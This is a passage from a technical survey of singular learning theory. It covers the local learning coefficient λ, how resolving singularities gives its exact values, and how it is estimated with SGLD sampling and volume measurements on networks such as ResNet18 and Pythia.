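| Relative flatness | Unchanged | Changes for units feeding the layer | Changes |
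| Relative flatness, standardized features | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Convolutional version | Unchanged | Changes for channels feeding the layer | Changes |
| Path-based flatness | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Trace of G⁻¹H, Euclidean G | Changes | Changes | Unchanged if G is transformed |

The local learning coefficient λ, the subject of the next section, is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

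Transformers have more symmetries than the table covers, as *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes. In a basic attention head, for example, the scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the scores unchanged. For a head of dimension 64, this gives 4,096 independent directions of change. Relative flatness at the output layer is the same after any of these changes because they leave the features unchanged, but it does not measure the curvature of any earlier layer.

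## Replacing the expansion when the Hessian is singular

If H has a zero eigenvalue, the Laplace formula gives a free energy of minus infinity. The true free energy stays finite, because Z_n(B) is at most the highest likelihood in the ball B times the prior probability of B.

The formula fails because Laplace's method integrates the Gaussian over all of space instead of over the ball. To see the effect, take a single direction with curvature h, 10,000 examples and a prior that is uniform between −1 and 1. The direction adds the following amounts to the free energy:

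| h | Laplace's method (nats) | Exact (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 0.0001 | −0.23 | 0.16 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −2.53 | 0.002 |
| 10⁻⁸ | −4.83 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0 |

From the third row down, Laplace's method gives a posterior wider than the prior. The exact contribution never falls below zero, because a direction the data do not constrain adds nothing to the free energy.

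A zero eigenvalue can mean that the loss is exactly constant in some direction, which requires only a small change to the expansion. It can also mean that the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, which changes the coefficient of log n.

### Minima that form a smooth surface

Suppose the training loss has the same lowest value L_min all over a smooth surface M, and at every point of M the Hessian has exactly r positive eigenvalues, one for each direction leading off the surface. Laplace's method works in those r directions. Apply it at each point of M, then integrate the results over the part of the surface inside the ball:

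F_n(B) ≈ nL_min + (r/2) log n − (r/2) log 2π − log ∫_{M∩B} φ(w) / √(det₊ H(w)) dS

Here det₊ H is the product of the r positive eigenvalues of H, and dS is an element of surface area. The number of curved directions r replaces the parameter count d, and an integral over the surface replaces the determinant at one point.

The integral covers the whole curve of minima. The product of the nonzero eigenvalues at the trained point is not enough, because it changes along the curve, as the two-weight model showed. For the loss (ab − 1)², the nonzero eigenvalue on the curve ab = 1 is 2(a² + b²), and with t = ½ log(a/b) as before, an element of the curve's length is √(a² + b²) dt. Dividing this length by the square root of the eigenvalue gives dt/√2 everywhere on the curve, so with a uniform prior each unit of t contributes equally.

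Direct integration in the area-preserving coordinates p = ab and t confirms the formula. With a prior density φ and a range of t of length T, the integral of exp(−n(p − 1)²) is φT√(π/n), up to an exponentially small error. Its negative logarithm contains ½ log n, the expected term for one curved direction.

Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves a version of this result for networks whose activation function is a power. If the derivative of the map from weights to functions has its maximum rank k at every weight setting that produces the true function, the coefficient of log n is k/2. The coefficient is smaller if the rank drops at some interior setting where no layer has degenerated. For example, in a network with eight parameters left after removing symmetries, the coefficient is 4 at rank eight and at most 3.75 at rank seven.

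### The Interpolating Information Criterion

A network that fits its training data exactly has a surface of zero-loss parameters, but the number of curved directions, r, is not fixed. An exact fit to n examples with K outputs each imposes N = nK equations on the weights. If these equations are independent, r equals N, so each new example adds K curved directions. An expansion that holds r fixed as n grows does not apply here.

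Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, keep n and d fixed and take a different limit. They divide the loss by a temperature and lower the temperature to zero, so that the posterior ends up entirely on the zero-loss surface. Let D be the N × d matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and let T = DDᵀ. The evidence then approaches

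∫_M φ(w) / √(det T(w)) dS

This is the probability density of the network's outputs at the observed labels when weights are drawn from the prior. For squared error, T has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Hessian up to a constant factor, so the integral has the same form as the one for a smooth surface. T is also the neural tangent kernel, whose determinant Ameli and colleagues estimated for a ResNet-50.

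Nobody can integrate over the whole surface of a large network. Hodgkinson and colleagues therefore sharpen the prior by raising it to the power 1/τ and let τ go to zero, which concentrates the integral at ŵ, the zero-loss point with the highest prior density. Write R for minus the log prior, w_φ for the peak of the prior, and ρ for the determinant of R's Hessian along the surface at ŵ, divided by the determinant of its full Hessian at w_φ. The free energy is then approximately

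[R(ŵ) − R(w_φ)]/τ + (N/2) log 2πτ + ½ log det T(ŵ) + ½ log ρ

Choosing the τ that minimizes this expression, multiplying by 2/N and dropping constants gives the criterion, where lower is better:

IIC = log[R(ŵ) − R(w_φ)] + (1/N) log det T(ŵ) + (1/N) log ρ − log N

The first term penalizes solutions far from the peak of the prior, and the second penalizes sharpness. No term penalizes the number of parameters.

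For linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the criterion reduces to 2 log ‖ŵ‖ + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n, where X holds the inputs. Doubling every input quadruples the curvature, which adds 2 log 2 to the second (sharpness) term. It also halves the weights needed for an exact fit, which subtracts 2 log 2 from the first term. The criterion therefore does not depend on the units of the inputs, although the sharpness term alone does.

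In an experiment with random subsets of 1,000 MNIST examples, Hodgkinson and colleagues compared linear models with varying numbers of random features. Away from the point where the numbers of features and examples are equal, the BIC on one side and the IIC on the other followed the rise and fall of the test error. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (Hu and Hodgkinson, 2026) extends the IIC to other penalties on the weights. The lasso, which penalizes the weights' absolute values, needed a new derivation because its penalty is not differentiable where a weight is zero.

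The criterion applies to regression with an exact fit. A classifier trained on cross-entropy never reaches zero loss at finite weights, so Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest scoring it with a squared loss on the probabilities instead. The derivation also requires T to be invertible and the prior to have a single peak on the surface.

### Where the surface crosses itself

The loss a²b² is zero on both axes of the plane, which cross at the origin. At a point (a, 0) the nonzero Hessian eigenvalue is 2a², so the surface formula integrates 1/(√2 |a|) along the axis. That integral diverges at a = 0, but the quadratic approximation fails within about 1/√n of the origin. Cutting the integral off at that distance leaves a factor proportional to log n, which the surface formula does not have.

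Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, found an expansion that covers such cases. Lau and colleagues state it for the neighbourhood of a minimum w* of the population loss:

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1)

The local learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. Both describe how the volume of good parameters shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero:

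V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

V(ε) is the volume inside B where the population loss is within ε of its minimum, and c is a constant. If m is 1 and ε is small, halving the tolerance ε requires λ extra bits. At a regular minimum, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which recovers the law from the first section.

The two formulas agree because exp(−nε) is negligible once ε is much larger than 1/n. The posterior therefore occupies roughly the volume V(1/n), which is c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant. A higher multiplicity m means more volume and so a lower free energy.

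*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) extends the description-length reading of this formula by considering the probability that a universal computer fed random bits prints the data. For models that a computer can evaluate, the negative log of that probability is at most Watanabe's expression plus a bounded term.

### Resolving the singularity

Write E(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the excess loss. If E is a product of powers of the coordinates, finding λ is simple arithmetic. Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates exist for any analytic function, a result called resolution of singularities. The calculation has four steps:

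1. Cover the neighbourhood of the minimum with patches, and in each patch write w as a function of new coordinates u, such that E = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d).
2. Work out how the change of coordinates stretches volume. The stretching factor also becomes a product of powers, |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|, times a smooth positive function. In this formula h_j is an exponent, not an eigenvalue of the Hessian.
3. Integrate E^z over the patch. Each coordinate contributes the integral of u^(2k_j z + h_j) from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1). This becomes infinite at z = −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j).
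4. Take the smallest of these ratios over all coordinates and patches: λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum in a single patch. A coordinate with k_j = 0 does not affect the loss, so leave it out.

Step 3 gives the volume exponent because the integral of E^z equals the integral of ε^z over the volume distribution. If V(ε) is ε^λ, this integral is λ/(z + λ), which becomes infinite at z = −λ. When two coordinates both attain the minimum, the product contains 1/(z + λ)², which corresponds to an extra factor of −log ε in the volume.

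The bowl w₁² + w₂² is a sum, so it needs a change of coordinates. Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The second factor is never zero, so k₁ = 1. The area element becomes |u₁| du₁ du₂, so h₁ = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The other patch swaps w₁ and w₂ and gives the same λ. With d weights, h₁ = d − 1 and λ = d/2.

For the loss (ab − 1)², the coordinates u₁ = ab − 1 and u₂ = b give E = u₁². The area element has no zero near the curve, so λ = ½ and m = 1. The loss a²b² is already a product, with k₁ = k₂ = 1 and h₁ = h₂ = 0. Both coordinates give ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

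For w₁²w₂⁴, the first coordinate gives ½ and the second, with k₂ = 2, gives ¼. The smaller value is λ, so λ is ¼, and m is 1 because only one coordinate gives that value. Up to a constant factor, this is the loss of a small network in Graziani's class, f(x) = w₁w₂²x², with a target of zero. For any other target that this network can produce, the minima form a smooth curve and λ is ½. The coefficient therefore depends on the function to be learned as well as on the architecture.

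### Checking by direct integration

The case a²b² is easy to verify. On the square where a and b lie between 0 and 1, the loss is below ε if ab < s, with s = √ε. When a is less than s, every b qualifies, which contributes an area of s. When a is larger, b must be below s/a, which contributes the integral of s/a from s to 1, or s log(1/s). The total is

V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The power of ε is ½ and there is one factor of log(1/ε), as λ = ½ and m = 2 require.

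The free energies of all four losses show the effect of λ on the growth with n. They assume a uniform prior on the square from −2 to 2 in both weights and a total loss of exactly n times the function shown:

| Loss | λ | m | F at n = 10,000 | F at n = 1,000,000 | Increase | Increase by Watanabe's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 10.84 | 15.44 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| (ab − 1)² | ½ | 1 | 5.79 | 8.09 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
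| a²b² | ½ | 2 | 4.17 | 6.19 | 2.02 | 1.90 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | ¼ | 1 | 2.76 | 3.90 | 1.14 | 1.15 |

The third row agrees least well because its remainder converges only at rate 1/log n. When fitting λ to free energies at realistic sample sizes, it is hard to distinguish a log log n term from a slightly smaller λ.

### The assumptions and how they fare on real data

Watanabe's theorem requires the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other to be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. The parameter space must also be compact, with a boundary defined by analytic inequalities, and the prior must be positive at w*. Networks with tanh or swish activations meet the analyticity condition, but ReLU networks do not in general, because ReLU has a kink at zero. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Aoyagi has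 obtained learning coefficients for some ReLU networks by separate arguments.

A further condition is relatively finite variance. Let f(x, w) = log p(x|w*) − log p(x|w) be the log-likelihood ratio, whose mean over the data distribution is the excess loss E(w). The condition requires a constant c₀ such that the mean of f² is at most c₀E(w) for every w. All parameters that minimize the loss must therefore give the same predictions.

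This can fail, for example, when the data are flips of a fair coin and the model only allows a probability of heads of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The settings 0.4 and 0.6 have equal population loss but different predictions. On a sample of n flips, their total losses differ by log 1.5 times the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which grows like √n and so outgrows any log n term.

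The condition holds automatically if some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, as in experiments where another network generates the labels. It is not guaranteed to hold for real images and text, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for such data.

The local version of the theorem also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the ball with the same loss. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = ½ at the point (0, 0.5), but a ball of radius 0.6 around this point reaches the axis w₂ = 0, where λ is ¼. The coefficient of log n in the ball's free energy is then ¼. A small enough ball always avoids the problem, but in a deep network nobody knows where the nearest more degenerate minimum lies, and the expansion needs more data to become accurate as the ball shrinks.

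The theorem also holds d fixed while n grows, and it does not specify the size of the O_P(1) remainder. An eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ contributes as much to λ as an eigenvalue of 1. For the 1,000-parameter spectrum from the soft rank illustration, λ is 500, but at 10,000 examples the complexity C grows by only 27.5 per unit increase in log n. Hu and Hodgkinson similarly object that criteria based on singular learning theory rely on large datasets and small models, and can fail when parameters outnumber examples.

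### Why coordinates do not matter

Curvature depends on the choice of parameters, as the coin in log-odds showed, but λ and m do not. The proof, which Lau and colleagues give, is short. Let ψ be new coordinates related to w by a map that is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. The set of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum is the same set of networks in both systems, but its volume changes by the factor |det ∂ψ/∂w|, averaged over the set. On a small closed ball this factor lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so

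c₁V(ε) ≤ V_ψ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε)

Constant multiples change the volume at any particular ε but not the powers of ε and −log ε, so λ and m stay the same.

The argument also applies to rescaling the weights of a ReLU network, since the rescaling is an invertible linear map that preserves the loss. In the two-weight model, λ is therefore ½ both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1.

Reparameterizing with a map that has no smooth inverse can change λ. For example, replacing w by v³ turns the loss w² into v⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6. Lau and colleagues use a similar construction, the model w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), to show that λ does not measure a function's complexity independently of the model. Here f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table, at w = 0, has λ = 1/16, while the identity, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2. A low λ means that a function is easy to reach in this parameterization,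 even if its description is long.

### Comparing minima with different λ

For two minima A and B of the same network, the difference in free energy is now

ΔF = nΔL_n + Δλ log n − Δm log log n + O_P(1)

Any difference in curvature is part of the last term, which stays bounded. A difference in λ grows with log n and eventually exceeds it. Suppose A is the more degenerate minimum, with λ lower by 10, and its loss is higher by 0.001 nats per example. Leaving out the smaller terms,

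ΔF = 0.001n − 10 log n

A has the lower free energy until n reaches about 117,000. The earlier regular example, where the curvature advantage was fixed at 115 nats, has a similar break-even point, but the two points move further apart as the loss gap shrinks. With a gap of 0.0001, the regular example breaks even at n = 1.15 million and this one at n = 1.42 million.

The sample size at which A's lower λ outweighs B's curvature advantage can be very large. If the losses are equal and B has a curvature advantage of 115 nats, a λ lower by 10 overcomes it at about 100,000 examples. If A's λ is lower by only ½, B's advantage lasts until n is about 10¹⁰⁰. Ranking minima by λ alone is therefore a claim about large n, and at a given sample size a big enough difference in curvature can still decide the comparison.

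The sampling noise in nΔL_n is another obstacle because it grows like √n, faster than log n. With the standard deviation of 0.1 nats per example assumed in the regular example, the noise exceeds 10 log n once n passes about 2.1 million. A difference in λ can determine the comparison for arbitrarily large n only if the two minima compute the same function, or functions whose losses agree closely on every example.

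### Exact values for deep linear networks

Finding the coordinates that resolve a singularity is hard, so exact values of λ are known for few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly at the origin for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the degree.

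The largest networks with exact values are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn without nonlinearities. Aoyagi proved the formula in 2024, and Lau and colleagues restate it. Let the layer widths, including input and output, be N₀ to N_L, and let q be the rank of the true linear map. The excess width of a layer is Δ_j = N_j − q. The formula uses a set of ℓ + 1 layers whose excess widths are all smaller than those outside the set. Their sum S must be at least ℓ times the largest excess width in the set and less than ℓ times the smallest one outside it. With a as the remainder when S is divided by ℓ,

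λ = q(N₀ + N_L − q)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½ Σ_{i<j} Δ_iΔ_j

where the last sum runs over pairs of layers in the set. When all widths are equal, the set contains every layer and ℓ is the number of weight matrices. For a width of 100 the formula gives:

| Weight matrices | Parameters | d/2 | λ, true map zero | λ, rank 50 | λ, rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
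| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 | 4,687.5 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 3,125 | 4,531.5 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 | 4,437.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,525 | 4,387.5 | 5,000 |

Adding layers raises the parameter count but never raises λ. If the true map has full rank, the minima form a smooth surface and the loss curves in 10,000 directions away from it, so λ is half that number, 5,000, at any depth. If the rank is lower, the surface crosses itself, and extra layers make the crossings more degenerate.

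*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) points out that Aoyagi's theorem assumes a linear target that the network can represent exactly. The theorem also gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest λ among the global minima, but a training run can reach a minimum with a larger λ.

### Bounds for networks with one hidden layer

For nonlinear networks, most results are upper bounds. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, studies networks without biases that have N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, where the true function needs only H* of the hidden units. The activation function must be analytic and zero at zero. The bound applies at the point where all weights of the unneeded units are zero.

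Each needed unit adds (M + N)/2 to the bound, half its number of weights, as in a regular model. Kurumadani describes the contribution of the unneeded units as a shopping problem. The budget is N(H − H*), the number of their incoming weights. The prices are the orders of the nonzero terms in the activation function's power series, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. With one input, M items are available at each price. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, up to M(H − H*) in total, and may buy a fraction of the last one. The unneeded units contribute half the number of items bought to the bound.

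For a tanh network with one input, one output, 100 hidden units and a true function of zero, the budget of 100 covers exactly ten items, because 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100. The bound is therefore 5, compared with 100 for half the parameter count, d/2. With 10 hidden units, the budget covers three items and a seventh of the fourth, so the bound is 11/7, compared with a d/2 of 10. These values agree with exact results that Aoyagi derived in 2009 for tanh networks with one input.

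The bound can be loose with more inputs. For a linear network with two weight matrices of width 100 and a true map of zero, it gives 5,000, while the exact value is 3,750. The bound requires that the network can represent the true function exactly. If the activation function is a nonlinear polynomial, the true function must also be zero.

Kurumadani's bound excludes ReLU because ReLU is not analytic. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The exact value of λ is not known for the ResNet image classifiers and transformer language models that Lau and colleagues studied, so researchers have to estimate it numerically.

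## Estimating complexity by sampling or by measuring volume

Perturbing the weights of a trained network gives an estimate of its complexity without factoring the Hessian. Lau and colleagues estimate the learning coefficient λ by sampling weights near a minimum and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate a volume by measuring how far the weights can move along random straight lines before the network's outputs change.

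### From the average loss to λ

Suppose that the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ. Draw weights with a density proportional to exp(−nβ × excess loss), where the inverse temperature β controls how close the draws stay to the minimum. The excess loss ε then has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. Lau and colleagues' estimator is

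λ̂ = nβ [⟨L_n(w)⟩ − L_n(w*)]

The angle brackets denote an average over weights with density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The second term, a Gaussian pull towards w* with strength γ, replaces the ball B, whose hard edge would make sampling more difficult.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following Watanabe. Any β would work with the population loss, but the sampler uses the training loss, whose minimum is at ŵ instead of w*. In a regular, correctly specified model, using the training loss lowers the average estimate from d/2 to (1 − β)d/2. The average would be zero at β = 1, which gives the ordinary posterior. Setting β to 1/log n makes the estimate only 7 per cent too low on average for a million examples, and the shortfall shrinks slowly towards zero as n grows.

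In a quadratic bowl, using ŵ in place of w* removes this shortfall. Researchers don't know w*, so they have to use trained weights anyway. Lau and colleagues worried that this uses the training data twice, but saw no harm from it in their experiments.

### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

To draw the weights, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches with added Gaussian noise. With η as the step size, the procedure is:

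1. Start at the trained weights w₀, which stand in for w*, and set β = 1/log n.
2. Pick a random batch of examples, compute its average loss and gradient, and record the loss.
3. Change the weights by −(η/2)[nβ × gradient + γ(w − w₀)], then add independent Gaussian noise of variance η to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the recorded loss stops rising. Discard the losses recorded so far, which are the burn-in.
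5. Continue sampling, average the new losses, subtract L_n(w₀) and multiply by nβ.

Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. Steps that are too small make the estimate too low, and steps that are too large make it too high or cause numerical overflow. They suggest a γ between 1 and 10, and in their main experiments they discard the first 90 per cent of each chain.

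To choose the step size η, they compute the acceptance probability that a related exact sampler would assign to each step, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average indicates numerical error, so the steps should be smaller. The paper's instruction to increase the step size in that case contradicts its explanation.

Negative estimates occur when the chain reaches points with lower loss than w₀, often because w₀ is not a minimum. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward w₀ can prevent this, but each can also stop the chain from exploring the surrounding region.

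### The estimate for a quadratic loss

In a quadratic bowl with curvatures h_i, the sampled weights have variance 1/(nβh_i + γ) along the i-th axis. The average rise in loss along that axis is half of h_i times this variance, so

λ̂ = ½ Σ_i nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ)

This is half the soft rank, with nβ in place of n and γ in place of α. Without the pull, every direction contributes ½, so the total is d/2. The pull lowers the total by ½ Σ_i γ/(nβh_i + γ), mostly in the flat directions.

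The 1,000-parameter spectrum from the section on eigenvalues has λ = 500. With 10,000 examples, nβ is 1,086, and the formula gives:

| Pull strength γ | λ̂ | Typical distance moved along each of the 900 flattest directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 46.7 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 462 | 290 |

The estimate gets close to 500 only when the pull is extremely weak, but the weights then move so far that a quadratic approximation to a real network's loss would not hold.

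Step size and chain length add further errors. The formulas here ignore the noise from using batches, and a_i stands for nβh_i + γ. A finite step size η multiplies the i-th contribution by 1/(1 − ηa_i/4), so the chain diverges once ηa_i reaches 4. After t steps, the contribution is about 1 − exp(−ηa_i t) times its final value. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest directions determine how long the chain must run.

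### The unproved step

Watanabe proved that the estimator is unbiased for large n if the weights stay in a small closed region that contains no minimum more degenerate than w*. A Gaussian pull does not confine the weights to such a region. Lau and colleagues proved that the free energy with the pull has a log n term with some coefficient λ̃, but only conjectured that λ̃ equals λ under suitable conditions on γ.

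The earlier example w₁²w₂⁴ shows why conditions on γ are necessary. The Gaussian centered at (0, 0.5), where λ is ½, has a small but nonzero density on the more degenerate axis w₂ = 0. If γ is fixed at 1, nearly all the probability moves to that axis as n grows, and the estimate approaches ¼. To prevent this, γ must grow at least in proportion to log n. It must also grow more slowly than nβ, or the Gaussian's pull would hide the curvature of the loss.

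### Tests on deep linear networks

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on 545 randomly generated deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. They ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, using smaller step sizes for larger networks. The estimates followed Aoyagi's theoretical values over the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by SGD, though some chains diverged.

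The data had no output noise, so the true weights were also an exact minimum of the training loss. The test therefore doesn't show how well the estimator works when w* and ŵ differ. Aoyagi's formula also gives only a lower bound on λ at a randomly chosen global minimum.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this second weakness by generating points whose local coefficient they could calculate exactly. Some were the most degenerate minima of their network. Others were more typical minima, for which the calculation was feasible only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers: two based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, which adapt the step size of each weight, and two that use momentum.

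Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD many chains diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. In networks with 1 million to 100 million parameters, the RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, gave less variable estimates, and ranked networks by λ more reliably. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because steps that are too large produce estimates far above d/2, which are easy to notice, while the Adam version deteriorates gradually.

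The results differed for the small networks, where the two momentum methods did best overall. The RMSProp and Adam versions consistently overestimated λ at typical minima, and plain SGLD underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. A sampler's error can therefore depend on how degenerate the minimum is, which could distort a comparison between two minima.

No existing theorem explains why these samplers work. The usual convergence proofs require a gradient that grows no faster than linearly with distance, but a linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than that when N is above 1. Deep linear networks are also an incomplete test of the samplers, because their λ is always half the number of independent constraints that locally define the minima, whereas in other networks it can be lower.

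### ResNet18 on CIFAR-10

Lau and colleagues then trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time, with five random seeds for each value. Higher learning rates (from 0.005 to 0.2), smaller batches (from 1,024 down to 16) and higher momentum (from 0 to 0.9) all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so the loss alone did not distinguish them. Explicit weight decay also lowered λ̂.

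Nobody knows the true λ of these networks, so the estimates can only be compared with one another. Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings for all the estimates in a comparison and removed the few negative or divergent ones by hand.

Under the quadratic formula, these chains appear to have been too short for flat directions to reach their full contribution. With 50,000 training images, nβ is 4,621. The step size was 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ was 1 and most chains had 3,000 steps. After 3,000 steps, a direction of curvature 1 has reached 94 per cent of its final contribution, one of curvature 0.1 has reached 24 per cent, and one of curvature 0.01 has reached 3 per cent.

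A direction far from equilibrium contributes about ½nβh_iηt to λ̂, which is proportional to the direction's curvature. In these directions λ̂ therefore behaves like the trace of the Hessian and, like the trace, depends on the scale of the weights. Because ResNet18 has normalization layers, a training method that enlarges the weights could lower λ̂ even if the network's function and λ stay the same.

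In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use λ to influence what a network learns. Two algorithms fit their bracket-classification data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other only counts them. They estimated how each training example affects λ for each algorithm, then reweighted the data to raise λ for the one they did not want. Retraining changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm. Reweighting can also affect training directly, so this does not prove that λ caused the change.

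### Compressibility of language models

Compression gives an independent check on estimates of λ for networks where its true value is unknown, because weights in a wide minimum need fewer bits. Urdshals and colleagues derive that a loss tolerance of ε requires approximately (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

They tested this on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats per token. Over a large range of checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with λ̂, with an R² of at least 0.98 after they excluded some points from the fits.

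The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both λ̂ and the number of levels rise during training, and a plot against the training step looks much the same. Also, under the rule, λ is proportional to the logarithm of the number of levels, not to the number itself.

The predicted size is also wrong. The estimates are in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. For the largest model, a λ̂ of 300 would imply less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but any rounding scheme of this kind needs more than one bit per weight.

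Other forms of compression gave mixed results. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank products became harder as λ̂ rose, except late in the largest model's training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight generally gave the expected result, but adding noise of equal size to every weight gave no clear pattern.

A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU, with four chains of only 100 steps each. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 because β = 1/log n did not give stable estimates. With these settings, a direction in the quadratic formula contributes at least half of its full amount only if its curvature is at least 10.

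### Volume along random directions

Scherlis and Belrose define the neighbourhood of a trained network with weights w₀ as the set of weights reachable along a straight line from w₀ without the outputs changing by more than a tolerance. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output probabilities, averaged over held-out inputs. This divergence is zero at w₀ and cannot be negative, so the method works even if w₀ is not a minimum of the loss. The local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the network's initialization distribution, usually a Gaussian, fall in this neighbourhood.

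The plain version of the method estimates ordinary volume. It draws random directions u, finds the distance r(u) to the edge in each direction by repeated bisection, and averages r(u)^d. This average times a known constant is an unbiased estimate of the volume. But in high dimensions, almost every sample is far too small, and the correct average depends on directions too rare to be sampled in practice.

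The reason is clearest for an ellipsoid, where 1/r(u)² is proportional to a weighted average of the curvatures. A random direction has a small component along every axis, so a typical radius depends on the arithmetic mean of the curvatures, while the true volume depends on their geometric mean. For the 1,000-parameter spectrum, the arithmetic mean is 0.01 and the geometric mean is 0.00000003. A typical sample therefore underestimates the log volume by about 6,400 nats, which is a factor of 10^2,780 in volume.

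Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by multiplying each random direction u by a preconditioner, a matrix P of determinant 1 that gives more weight to flat directions. They then divide each sample by ‖Pu‖^d, which keeps the estimate unbiased. If the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid and P is proportional to H^(−½), every sample gives the exact volume, and the method reproduces the log-determinant.

For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose build the preconditioner P from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores. They can compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume, because an unbiased positive estimate has at most a one in ten chance of being more than ten times too large. A tenfold overestimate is negligible on a logarithmic scale, so the largest estimate is almost certainly the most accurate. On a network with 4,810 parameters, the diagonal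 of the Hessian and Adam's averages both improved the estimates greatly. The full Hessian of the divergence gave almost no improvement, and they could not fully explain why.

For Pythia 31M, with a tolerance of 0.01 nats, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of drawing an equivalent network at random as one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). This corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed to store each one in single precision. Part of the excess may come from trained weights far outside the usual range at initialization. The excess may also mean that the estimated volume is still much too small, and they say they do not know how close it is to the true volume.

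They also found that the estimated volume grows with the tolerance ε roughly as ε^(d/2), as it would for a regular model. The method may produce this scaling even when the model is not regular. A random direction nearly always has some component along the steep axes, so for a quadratic cost the radius r along that direction grows like √ε, and r^d like ε^(d/2), even if most axes are exactly flat. The exponent is therefore not evidence that λ is close to d/2.

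The estimated volume fell as Pythia trained. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to fit its training set but do badly on a separate set of images. Its estimated volume was larger than that of a normally trained copy until about step 30,000, but smaller by the end of training. The error in the volume estimate depends on the spread of the curvatures, so it could differ between the two networks and affect the comparison.

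### Local entropy and the full free energy

Local entropy is a related measure with a soft boundary:

log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²) dw

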